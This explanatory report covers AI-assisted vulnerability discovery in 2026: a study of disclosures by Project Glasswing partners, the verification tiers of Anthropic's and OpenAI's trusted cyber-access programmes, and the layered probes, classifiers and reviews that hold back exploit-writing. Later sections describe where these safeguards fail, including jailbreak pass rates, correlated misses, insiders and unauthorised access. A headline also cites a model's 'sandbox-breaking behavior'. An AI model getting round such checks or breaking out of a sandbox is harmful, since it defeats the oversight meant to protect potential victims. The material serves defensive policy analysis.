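Anthropic's figures show how much the partners found, but not how much they would have found without Mythos Preview. In a November 2026 study, Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, tried to estimate the difference. The study uses data on 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all have a CVE identifier, the standard public label for a known flaw. The records show which company's product each flaw affects and often who found it, and other databases show whether attackers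 have used it.

The study treats 13 firms as having access: the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. It mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models in September 2025, before Glasswing existed, so none of these firms could join, whereas many other companies might have been among the unnamed organisations that got access in June. Russian firms were also barred, but few of them publish CVEs. Mosk could add only nine, with ten vulnerabilities between them, and adding them barely changed the result.

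Mosk used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose the partners' disclosures tripled while those of the Chinese firms rose by half. The partners' growth would be twice as large (3 ÷ 1.5), and the method would attribute this doubling to access. The equation is

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access + error,

where *N* is the number of vulnerabilities that a firm disclosed in a month, and *access* is 1 for partners once they have the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for some companies always disclosing more than others, and the month effect for changes that affect everyone.

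From October 2025 to September 2026, *β* was 0.784, which means the partners' disclosures grew about 2.2-fold (e^0.784) relative to those of the Chinese firms. Each partner had been disclosing 29 vulnerabilities a month, and this growth amounts to about 36 more. A test designed for small numbers of treated firms puts the growth between 1.4-fold and 3.4-fold. Disclosures of high-impact flaws grew about 2.5-fold, so the partners were not just publishing trivial bugs. They were probably not clearing out old reports either, because disclosures of flaws that had waited more than three months hardly changed.

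### Did Mythos Preview cause the rise?

The partners' disclosures clearly rose, but it is less certain how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview, because the estimate depends heavily on which comparison is used.

| Comparison | Estimated change in partners' disclosures |
| --- | --- |
| All 267 Chinese firms | +119% |
| Only the 27 largest or best-known Chinese technology firms | about +90% |
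| All Chinese firms, with a separate allowance for Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| All Chinese firms, with a pretend launch a year earlier | −3% |

The pretend launch is reassuring, because the partners were not already pulling ahead a year before. The allowance for Opus 4.6 matters more, because Anthropic had released that model publicly in February 2026 but Chinese firms could not use it. When Mosk separates out the period from February onwards, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls by nearly half. The study makes no similar allowance for later public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were also unavailable to the Chinese firms. The estimate of 119% therefore probably includes some of the benefit of widely available American models.

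The comparison with firms outside China avoids part of this problem, because those firms could use the same public models. But it covers only two months after the launch, and the estimate is imprecise. At least one of the 26 firms, Cloudflare, seems to have had Mythos Preview by then, since Anthropic's May update describes what Cloudflare found with the model. If anything, this would make the 40% estimate slightly too low.

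Anthropic did not choose its partners at random. They are among the world's largest software makers, with security teams and money that most Chinese firms in the study lack. These differences don't distort the estimate if they stayed constant, but they would if they grew during 2026. For instance, the partners might have hired more staff to search for flaws because of the publicity around Glasswing, and Mosk's method would count the flaws those staff found as an effect of access.

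Vulnerabilities credited to the average partner's own team rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is good evidence that the model helped. Reports from outsiders rose by more, from about 18 to 54. Some of these outsiders may have worked for Anthropic or another partner, but about 33 of the 54 reports came from individuals with no listed employer, who probably used public tools. The partners' own teams account for about a third of the total increase, or two fifths counting flaws that a company published without crediting anyone.

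Firms also do not publish every flaw they find. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview by late May, but Mosk's data contain no Cloudflare vulnerabilities for April and May and only about five for the next four months. A company that runs its own online service can repair it without publishing anything. The study could therefore understate how much the model helped such companies and overstate its effect on companies that simply began publishing more.

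### Why fixes were no slower

Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures slowed repairs, which seems to contradict Anthropic's account of a patching bottleneck. Compared with other companies, the partners were at least about as quick as before to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers. The results rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Organisations that distribute versions of Linux had no access to the model, but they typically still passed on fixes for the partners' flaws within a day.

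These measures include only flaws that someone had already fixed and disclosed. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, while the study implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month for all 13 firms. Most of the flaws awaiting fixes could therefore be missing from the data, even if the firms kept up with the ones they published. The partners are also mostly large companies with paid staff, whereas Anthropic's open-source reports often went to volunteers.

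Mosk's data also don't show when ordinary organisations installed the fixes.

### Outside researchers moved to other code

Companies pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, usually through bug bounty programmes. When the companies began finding more flaws themselves, these researchers had less to gain from searching the same code. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who were credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on partners' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products than researchers who had not worked on them. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the products of other companies outside China, and were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month.

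Outside reports to the partners still rose overall, mostly because of newcomers, even as some established researchers moved elsewhere. The move could protect more people, because smaller companies get more attention from experienced researchers. The effect per person was small, at about one fewer flaw in partners' code every two years among the 981 researchers who had focused mainly on that code. Part of the decline may have begun in 2025, before anyone had Mythos Preview.

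### Firms in excluded countries

Chinese firms also disclosed more vulnerabilities after April, but the partners' disclosures grew much faster. Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control because it gives a useful technology to firms in some countries and withholds it from firms in others, even though a private company made the decision. If the extra disclosures reflect real repairs, the excluded firms' products have become less secure relative to those of their American competitors. This also affects people outside China, since firms such as Lenovo and the router maker TP-Link sell worldwide.

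Mosk sees no sign that China introduced new restrictions on disclosing flaws in response to Glasswing, which could have distorted this comparison. Chinese law already required companies to report flaws to the government within two days and restricted sharing details abroad. But published vulnerabilities in Chinese products rose from about 157 a month to 193, and the share that went through independent organisations hardly changed. However, flaws that the authorities kept entirely secret would not appear in the data.

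### Were attackers any worse off?

Before the launch, attackers had used 1.4% of the partners' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it is less consistent over other periods and with the other comparison group.

| Share of partners' flaws that attackers used | Before, and change relative to Chinese firms | Before, and change relative to 26 large firms outside China |
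| --- | --- | --- |
| Within one month of disclosure | 1.4%, down 0.9 points | 1.6%, down 0.6 points (could be chance) |
| Within three months | 1.7%, down 0.8 points (could be chance) | 1.9%, down 1.2 points |
| Already in use when disclosed | 1.2%, down 0.8 points | 1.4%, down 0.9 points |

The share of published flaws that attackers use can fall just because more flaws are published. Suppose attackers use 14 of 1,000 published flaws, or 1.4%. If defenders then publish 2,800 flaws in the same length of time and attackers still use 14, the share falls by 0.9 points to 0.5%. The partners' average number of disclosures per month rose about fourfold, from 29 to 116, which could account for the whole fall.

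The number of exploited flaws is therefore a better test, and it did not change significantly. Mosk compared the partners with the large firms outside China, because attacks on Chinese products usually come to light much later. Both before and after the launch, the partners disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months. The estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%. Mosk concludes that the data rule out a doubling of attacks. This holds for the three-month period, but attacks within the first month may still have doubled.

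This gives some reassurance about a different danger, that publishing so many more flaws would help attackers. A standard forecasting system rated the additional flaws about as likely to be attacked as earlier ones, yet the number that attackers used didn't rise noticeably. But only five of the partners' flaws from the launch period were first attacked within 90 days of disclosure, so a moderate increase would be hard to see.

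Most of the fall in the exploited share came from flaws that attackers were already using when the software maker disclosed them. Mosk calls these zero-days, although in some cases the maker may have known about the flaw before disclosing it. Attackers can't have learned of these flaws from the disclosure. If Glasswing helped partners find flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days should eventually fall.

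The share of zero-days fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of zero-days did not change significantly, as one would expect if the partners were mainly adding flaws that attackers weren't using. Companies often discover zero-days because someone has noticed an attack, whereas a model finds flaws by reading code, so adding many of its findings lowers the share almost automatically. Mosk therefore treats the lower share as suggestive and doesn't claim that the partners found the flaws before attackers did.

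It may be too early to tell. Before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already developed many of the zero-days that came to light after April. The partners also disclose only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect within six months.

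## How are trusted users verified, and what does each tier unlock?

Anthropic picked its roughly 200 Project Glasswing partners itself. That can't work for the many thousands of other people who look for vulnerabilities, so Anthropic and OpenAI also run trusted access programmes. Users apply and prove who they are, and those approved get security help that the companies block for everyone else. Both companies now sort approved users into tiers, with stricter checks for tiers that permit more dangerous work.

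### What a developer needs to know

Suppose someone asks a model to help break into a hospital's network and says the hospital hired them to test it. The developer would need more than one check to find out who this person is, whether they work in security, whether the hospital agreed to the test, and whether the person typing is the one the developer approved.

| What the developer needs to know | Checks that help | What can still go wrong |
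| --- | --- | --- |
| Who the user is | Government photo ID and a selfie, or a company's registration details | A real, correctly identified person can have bad intentions |
| Whether their work is legitimate | Published vulnerabilities, professional certificates, client references | A genuine tester can also do dishonest work |
| Whether they may test this system | A promise to test only with permission, and records that the developer can review | The promise may be false |
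| Whether the account is still in their hands | Hardware keys, short-lived credentials, company-controlled devices | The rightful user can misuse it |

Permission to test a system is the hardest to check, because no register lists who may test what. Anthropic asks companies' own testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic then knows that the team has a sensible procedure, but not whether a particular request concerns an approved system.

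Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that an identity check connects a real person to an account, while a hardware key protects that account at every later login. Without the key, a thief who took over a verified account would also get its privileges.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme originally had a single level of access, which reduced the blocks on its Opus and Sonnet models but left out Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on October 6, introduced three tiers, each of which includes Mythos. Until then, Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, according to Park's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Individual researchers with a passport and a paid account can now apply to use its successor, Mythos 5.2,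 but most attack work is still blocked for them.

Nobody needs approval to review code, patch known flaws or look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. On Anthropic's public models, separate automated systems called classifiers check requests for most other security work and can block them. The tiers relax these blocks by different amounts.

Defense Access covers investigating attacks, analysing malware and confirming that suspected vulnerabilities are real. Anthropic's current rules, set out on its help page *Cyber Verification Program*, open this tier to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, bug hunters and individual researchers. An organisation can give access to any number of its security staff by default. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

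Red Team Access adds penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit writing. It is for penetration testing firms and red teams, the specialists who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 approved users. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Applicants who qualify for Defense Access can use it while they wait.

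Specialized Access permits authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. An organisation can have up to 25 approved users. To qualify, an applicant has to show which tests it needs to do that Red Team Access doesn't allow, so operating a power grid isn't enough. Anthropic has no target for review times because it examines every applicant in depth together with the US government. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, reports that Glasswing members move to this tier without new approval for the models they already use.

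In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request with stated malicious intent, though this doesn't stop people who hide their intent.

#### Evidence and security rules

Red Team applicants must prove their identity and show evidence of security work. A testing firm needs one of four proofs in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for a published vulnerability. Such credit is probably easier to get now that cheap models can find real flaws. A company's own red team needs evidence of both the company's security programme, such as a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year, and the team's skill, such as certificates in offensive security. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check itself in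 public registries over screenshots or LinkedIn profiles.

Approved users also have to protect their accounts. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, which is more than one proof of identity at login. It also limits API keys, which let a program use the model, to seven days. Anyone who copies a key can use it until it expires, which would be three and a half days on average for a key stolen at a random moment during its week.

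From December 15, 2026, Defense Access users will need a login method that resists phishing (the use of fake login pages to steal credentials). They won't be able to use API keys, so their programs will have to get short-lived credentials by proving which approved system they run on. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on every device.

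Anthropic stores data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags. Data retention is a drawback for security teams, whose requests may describe unfixed flaws in their own systems. Organisations that already had permission to use Mythos or Fable without data retention can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud infrastructure that they control.

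#### Work for clients

Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting, but not work for clients. A firm needs separate approval for client work, usually as a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished reports or patches. Companies can also apply to sell defensive products built on the model, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic explained in August that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it, so handing over only a finished patch is much safer.

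Anthropic may also refuse an organisation because of where it operates or who its customers are. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic mentions the risk that someone could compel a company to hand over its access. It also says it will be more cautious with companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

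OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join a separate, invite-only programme. In April, OpenAI planned to expand trusted access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

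On August 10, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, writing exploits and advanced vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says some individuals have Red access as an exception. Organisations can apply for either, and their administrators choose which employees or projects get access.

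An individual needs a paid account and a hardware security key before starting the identity check. Persona, which also verifies Anthropic's users, runs the check using a government ID. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

A hardware key is a small physical device that the user plugs into a computer or holds against a phone. It protects an account in these steps:

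1. When the user registers the device, it creates two matching codes, a private one that never leaves it and a public one that it gives to OpenAI.
2. At each login, OpenAI sends the device a new random number.
3. The device signs the number with its private code.
4. OpenAI uses the public code to check the signature.

A stolen password is therefore useless. A fake login page doesn't help a thief either, because the device ties its private code to the real site's address. OpenAI also requires a private code that can't be copied to another device, which rules out passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager.

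OpenAI's August announcement gave September 1, 2026 as the deadline for this requirement, and Biometric Update repeated that date. OpenAI's later help pages give existing individual members until October 1 to meet it and keep their access, so OpenAI seems to have given them an extra month.

#### Which models each tier covers

Approval for Blue reduces refusals on some models, but OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on the newest and strongest general models unless the organisation also has Red.

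| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, except for Blue users in organisations that also have Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
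| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI trained the versions with "Cyber" in their names for security work. Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6 Cyber but needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also connect from approved internet addresses, so a stolen key wouldn't work from an attacker's own computer.

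Even for approved users, the reduced safeguards are off by default. Someone has to switch them on for each request or project. This limits the damage if an AI agent doing routine work on the same account goes wrong.

### How much the entry tiers unlock

Many defenders complained in 2026 that AI models refused legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The AI companies' own tests suggest that their entry tiers help little with the most aggressive security work.

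OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced attack work, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. Blue turns off the systems that screen requests, but the model itself still refuses most of them. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the older GPT-5.5 Cyber.

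Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Pogorelec reports that without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four (8%) succeeded. Those four could all have come from the same operation, so 8% isn't a good estimate of how often a different attack would get through. Someone who kept trying would leave Anthropic a record of blocked requests, which is one reason it insists on keeping data.

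Despite these results, the entry tiers could still enable harm. On the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6 Cyber under the standard length limit for each attempt. A model that refuses 98% of one set of attack requests can evidently still write exploits in other settings. OpenAI ran ExploitBench in its own isolated environment, so an ordinary Blue user might get more refusals.

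Red therefore gives users a model that differs from Sol at least as much in refusing fewer requests as in skill. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored higher than Sol on two of OpenAI's other tests, but lower on one that asks models to find and report vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter reports. Still, a model that refuses fewer requests is very useful to someone who does this work every day. OpenAI staff used GPT-5.6 Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give a user more control than the system should allow.

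### The programmes side by side

| | Anthropic Defense | Anthropic Red Team | Anthropic Specialized | OpenAI Blue | OpenAI Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main work | Investigating attacks, confirming flaws | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Testing critical infrastructure | Reviewing code, investigating attacks | Penetration tests, vulnerability research |
| Open to individuals | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only by exception |
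| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 | Administrator decides | Administrator decides |
| Newest models with fewer blocks | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 | Same | Same | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber (separate approval) |
| Account security | Multi-factor login, phishing-resistant from December 15 | Phishing-resistant login, background checks, company-controlled devices | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on and malware protection | Hardware key for individuals | Stronger checks during onboarding |
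| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Same | Same | Separate from approval | Separate from approval |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None | None given | None given |

The main difference is that Anthropic includes its strongest model, Mythos, in every tier and varies what it blocks, while OpenAI mostly reserves reduced refusals on its newest models for Red. OpenAI relies less on classifiers to separate defence from attack within one model. Anthropic gives individual defenders a better model, but only for tasks that its classifiers correctly recognise as defence.

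Park reports that Google gave selected cyber defence organisations access to its Gemini 4 Argon model through the Fairwind Program before releasing it generally. This seems closer to Project Glasswing than to a programme with tiers and individual applications. It is unclear whether Google also verifies individual researchers.

### A bug hunter and a testing firm apply

An independent bug hunter might suspect that a shop's website lets customers see each other's orders. Even if the shop's bug bounty rules allow testing, a public model might refuse to help confirm the flaw.

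To apply for Defense Access at Anthropic, the bug hunter shows a passport, takes a selfie and describes the work. If all goes well, approval takes about two days, and Mythos then helps confirm the flaw. Using Mythos costs extra on the cheapest paid plan. Defense Access doesn't include help with writing a full exploit, which requires Red Team Access.

To start OpenAI's process, a bug hunter registers a hardware key and a second secure login method. Registering both turns off password logins and codes sent by email or text message. After the identity check, the Blue tier gives them fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra behaves as it does for everyone else. A bug hunter who later removes the only qualifying key from the account can lose access and have to verify their identity again.

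A six-person testing firm that breaks into clients' networks under contract could qualify through Anthropic's route for small firms, even if it was founded only 18 months ago and has no accreditation or published vulnerabilities. It needs business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. It can get Defense Access within days while it waits for Red Team Access.

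Even then, the firm can only test its own systems. It has to apply again to offer a managed service to clients, which takes about another week. If Anthropic meets its target speeds, the firm could start paid work with the model after about three weeks, though current delays would make the wait longer.

At OpenAI, the firm's administrator requests Daybreak Red. The rules allow tests on systems the firm doesn't own if it has explicit permission, but ban use in "customer-facing workflows". Testing a client's network under contract seems to be allowed, as long as only the firm's staff use the model. However, OpenAI sends companies with external products or services to a separate partner programme, so a cautious firm would ask OpenAI before starting.

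Individual bug hunters can't normally get the top tier in either programme, however skilled they are. This matters because individuals find many flaws. In Mosk's data, they found most of the flaws that outsiders reported to the Glasswing partners after the launch.

### What the checks can't establish

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, says that its identity and professional checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The checks cover an applicant's past and present, but misuse would come after approval. An honest employee can later become angry with a company, get into debt or take a bribe.

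People can also lend their real identities to others, which identity checks are worse at catching than stolen documents. Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, describes a 62-year-old American who let others use his name and top secret clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs in 2025. Few of the applications succeeded. They wanted jobs, not access to an AI model, but the case shows why a real name and even a government background check don't prove who will do the work.

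Insiders are a problem for organisations of any size. The Discord group that reportedly got into Mythos Preview in April included someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic's user limits reduce this risk within each organisation, but they don't cap the total number of users. Suppose again that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a given month. An organisation with 75 approved users has a 0.75% chance of a leak that month. If 100 organisations each have 75 users, the chance of at least one leak somewhere is about 53%.

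A developer has to rely on monitoring to catch these cases. Monitoring works best against users who do something clearly outside their approved work. It is much less useful when a penetration tester with Red Team Access attacks a network without permission, because the requests can look exactly like those from an authorized test. The developer might then learn of the misuse only from the victim or the tester's employer.

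Verification is still useful. People who have shown a passport know that the developer can give their name to the police, which should put off many criminals who would misuse an anonymous account. Bans also work better on verified users, because a banned anonymous user can open another account.

### What honest users pay

Applicants have to trust several companies with sensitive documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona, not Anthropic, collects and holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's system when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on the images or share them for marketing, though it will respond to valid legal demands. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported in April that some people still worried the companies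 would use their data for other purposes. Security researchers have particular reason to be cautious because they know how often companies lose data.

Some people can't apply. Anthropic accepts only physical, unexpired, government-issued photo IDs, so a digital driving licence or temporary paper ID doesn't count. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and rejects anyone under 18. Open-source maintainers live in many countries, and a project's users get less protection if its maintainer lives in an excluded country.

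The checks can also reject people who seem to qualify. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the ID check but failing OpenAI's overall review. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. An OpenAI representative replied that the programme had no retries or appeals and that staff could not explain the rejection. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't share, but the lack of an appeal is a problem even if such cases are rare.

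OpenAI now lets applicants try again if the system offers another attempt, although support staff still can't overturn or explain a decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and has a form for people who can't complete the ID check.

Stricter checks stop more attackers but also reject more honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them with bad intentions. One set of checks stops 80 attackers and wrongly rejects 3% of the 9,900 honest applicants, or 297 people. A stricter set stops 90 attackers and wrongly rejects 10%, or 990 people. The stricter checks turn away 693 more honest people to stop ten more attackers. That is probably a bad trade for a tier that mostly helps people confirm and patch flaws, and a good one for a tier that permits attacks on power grids. This is the best argument for having tiers, and it suggests that the entry tier should mostly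 err towards accepting applicants.

OpenAI has also removed access from some individual Blue accounts it had already approved, after finding and correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It emailed the owners to apologise, writing "This was our error", and told them to verify themselves again. They had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of getting their access back. OpenAI hasn't said what the fault was or how many people it affected. Since OpenAI responded by removing access, the fault had probably approved some people without checking them properly.

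## How is the ability withheld from everyone else?

Anthropic sells the same model to the public and to approved security teams. In the public version, Claude Fable, classifiers intercept most requests for dangerous security work, while approved users of Claude Mythos face fewer blocks. OpenAI also lets anyone use GPT-6 Astra, but sets stricter limits on security work for people without special access. In both cases the ability remains in the model, and the developer relies on several layers of checks to stop unapproved users from using it.

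### One model under two names

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had no reliable way to block the model's most dangerous outputs. It then moved staff from other teams onto the problem, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on it in the month before the next launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* introduced both models on June 9. The two have identical weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model.

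When Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, an older public model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. Anthropic can therefore sell the model's skill at programming or finance without selling its skill at writing exploits.

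Rerouting a request to Opus 4.8 is better for users than refusing it, and it adds little risk because attackers could already use that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 concludes that Fable gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber tests. This conclusion can hold only for requests the classifiers catch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. This seems too strong, since Opus 4.8 earned more than a third of the points on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests.

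Anthropic also sells some of the restricted ability as a code-scanning service. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through Claude Security without joining the Cyber Verification Program. They get a list of flaws and suggested patches, but no direct access to the model.

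Anthropic defines its cyber risk levels in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document about its legal duties. A Tier 1 model can help with attacks that use known techniques, while a Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 on September 1, the same day OpenAI rated Astra Critical, but still chose to block the public from using the model's attack skills.

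### Following one request

Suppose someone who has obtained a company's login software asks Fable for a working exploit. The request can meet these checks:

1. **Screening:** A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, looks for signs of security work. It runs on all traffic.
2. **Classification:** If the probe flags the request, a separate language model examines the conversation. Anthropic combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block it.
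3. **Rerouting:** Opus 4.8 gets the blocked request, and may refuse it too. Customers who build their own software on Fable have to set up this step themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.
4. **Refusal:** If the classifiers miss the request, Fable may still decline, because Anthropic trained it to turn down dangerous work.
5. **Later review:** Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days by default and searches them for misuse, including attacks spread over many requests. It can then improve the classifiers or close the account.

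OpenAI uses similar layers for Astra, but has recently put more effort into training the model itself to refuse. The company also rates accounts by risk. If an account looks risky, Astra refuses a wider range of security requests, and the monitoring systems examine more of the user's activity together. This helps when each request looks harmless and only the pattern is suspicious.

Layered safeguards work best when they fail on different requests. Suppose the model complies with 10% of harmful requests, the classifiers miss 5%, and later review misses half. If these failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25% of harmful requests succeed unnoticed. But a request that gets past the model is probably also harder for a classifier to recognise. If the classifiers miss half of the requests that get past the model, 2.5% of harmful requests succeed unnoticed, ten times as many.

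Review after the fact also can't take back an exploit someone has already received. Such review is more useful against people who need the model's help for days or weeks. Anthropic accepts that some jailbreaks will probably always exist, and aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

### What Fable is meant to block

After relaunching Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers were meant to do with different kinds of security work.

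| Kind of work | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
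| Benign | Writing secure code, installing patches, investigating attacks | Allow it, with some mistakes |

Anthropic deliberately blocks much of the low-risk work by setting its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very safe to get through. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only work that Anthropic considered unlikely to cause harm.

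### Why flaw-finding is harder to police than ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to restore them. Few honest people need new ransomware, and a request to write it is a request for something harmful, so Anthropic can ban this work without blocking much legitimate use.

Finding flaws is part of ordinary code review. A programmer who asks a model to check a function for mistakes, perhaps without mentioning security, wants to know about a missing length check whether or not it lets an attacker take over the machine. A model that didn't report such mistakes would be a poor coding assistant, and the programmer might ship the flaw.

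Anthropic's original rule for Fable 5 was to block the model only from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. This is close to the definition of uplift, but it is difficult to enforce. When a request arrives, nobody knows which flaw the model will find or whether another model would have found it. The flaws that should be blocked also change whenever someone releases a better public model.

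Since September, Anthropic has used a simpler rule. It lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks searches of compiled binaries, the form that computers run, because it thinks attackers use that technique more often than defenders do. Companies often distribute only the binary, so the people with the source code are usually the ones who can fix the software. The rule is rough, because attackers can read open-source code too, and a hospital checking its own equipment may have only the binary.

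The change means that Anthropic no longer withholds much of the model's ability to find flaws in source code. It mainly withholds the next step, writing the exploit. Anthropic's own tests, which it ran without safeguards, suggest that this was a sensible place to draw the line in September:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that found a flaw in open-source software | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
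| Top scores for exploiting a flaw on the same test | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws, out of 250 attempts | 245 | 221 | 131 |

The public could already use Opus 5 to search source code, and it found flaws about as often as either Mythos model but was much worse at exploiting them. So letting Fable 5.1 search source code probably added little to what attackers could do, while letting it write exploits would have added a lot.

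This may no longer be true of the November models. In a test of whether models could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Pogorelec adds that, according to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Neither result is conclusive, because the training data may have described some of the published flaws, and the firm's figure leaves out how many bugs the other models found and Mythos missed. But Fable 5.2 has the same weights as Mythos 5.2, so if it follows the September rule, anyone can now apply most of this improvement to any source code they have.

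### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

On September 1, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's refusals therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. These rates describe the test requests and don't measure how likely a determined attacker is to fail.

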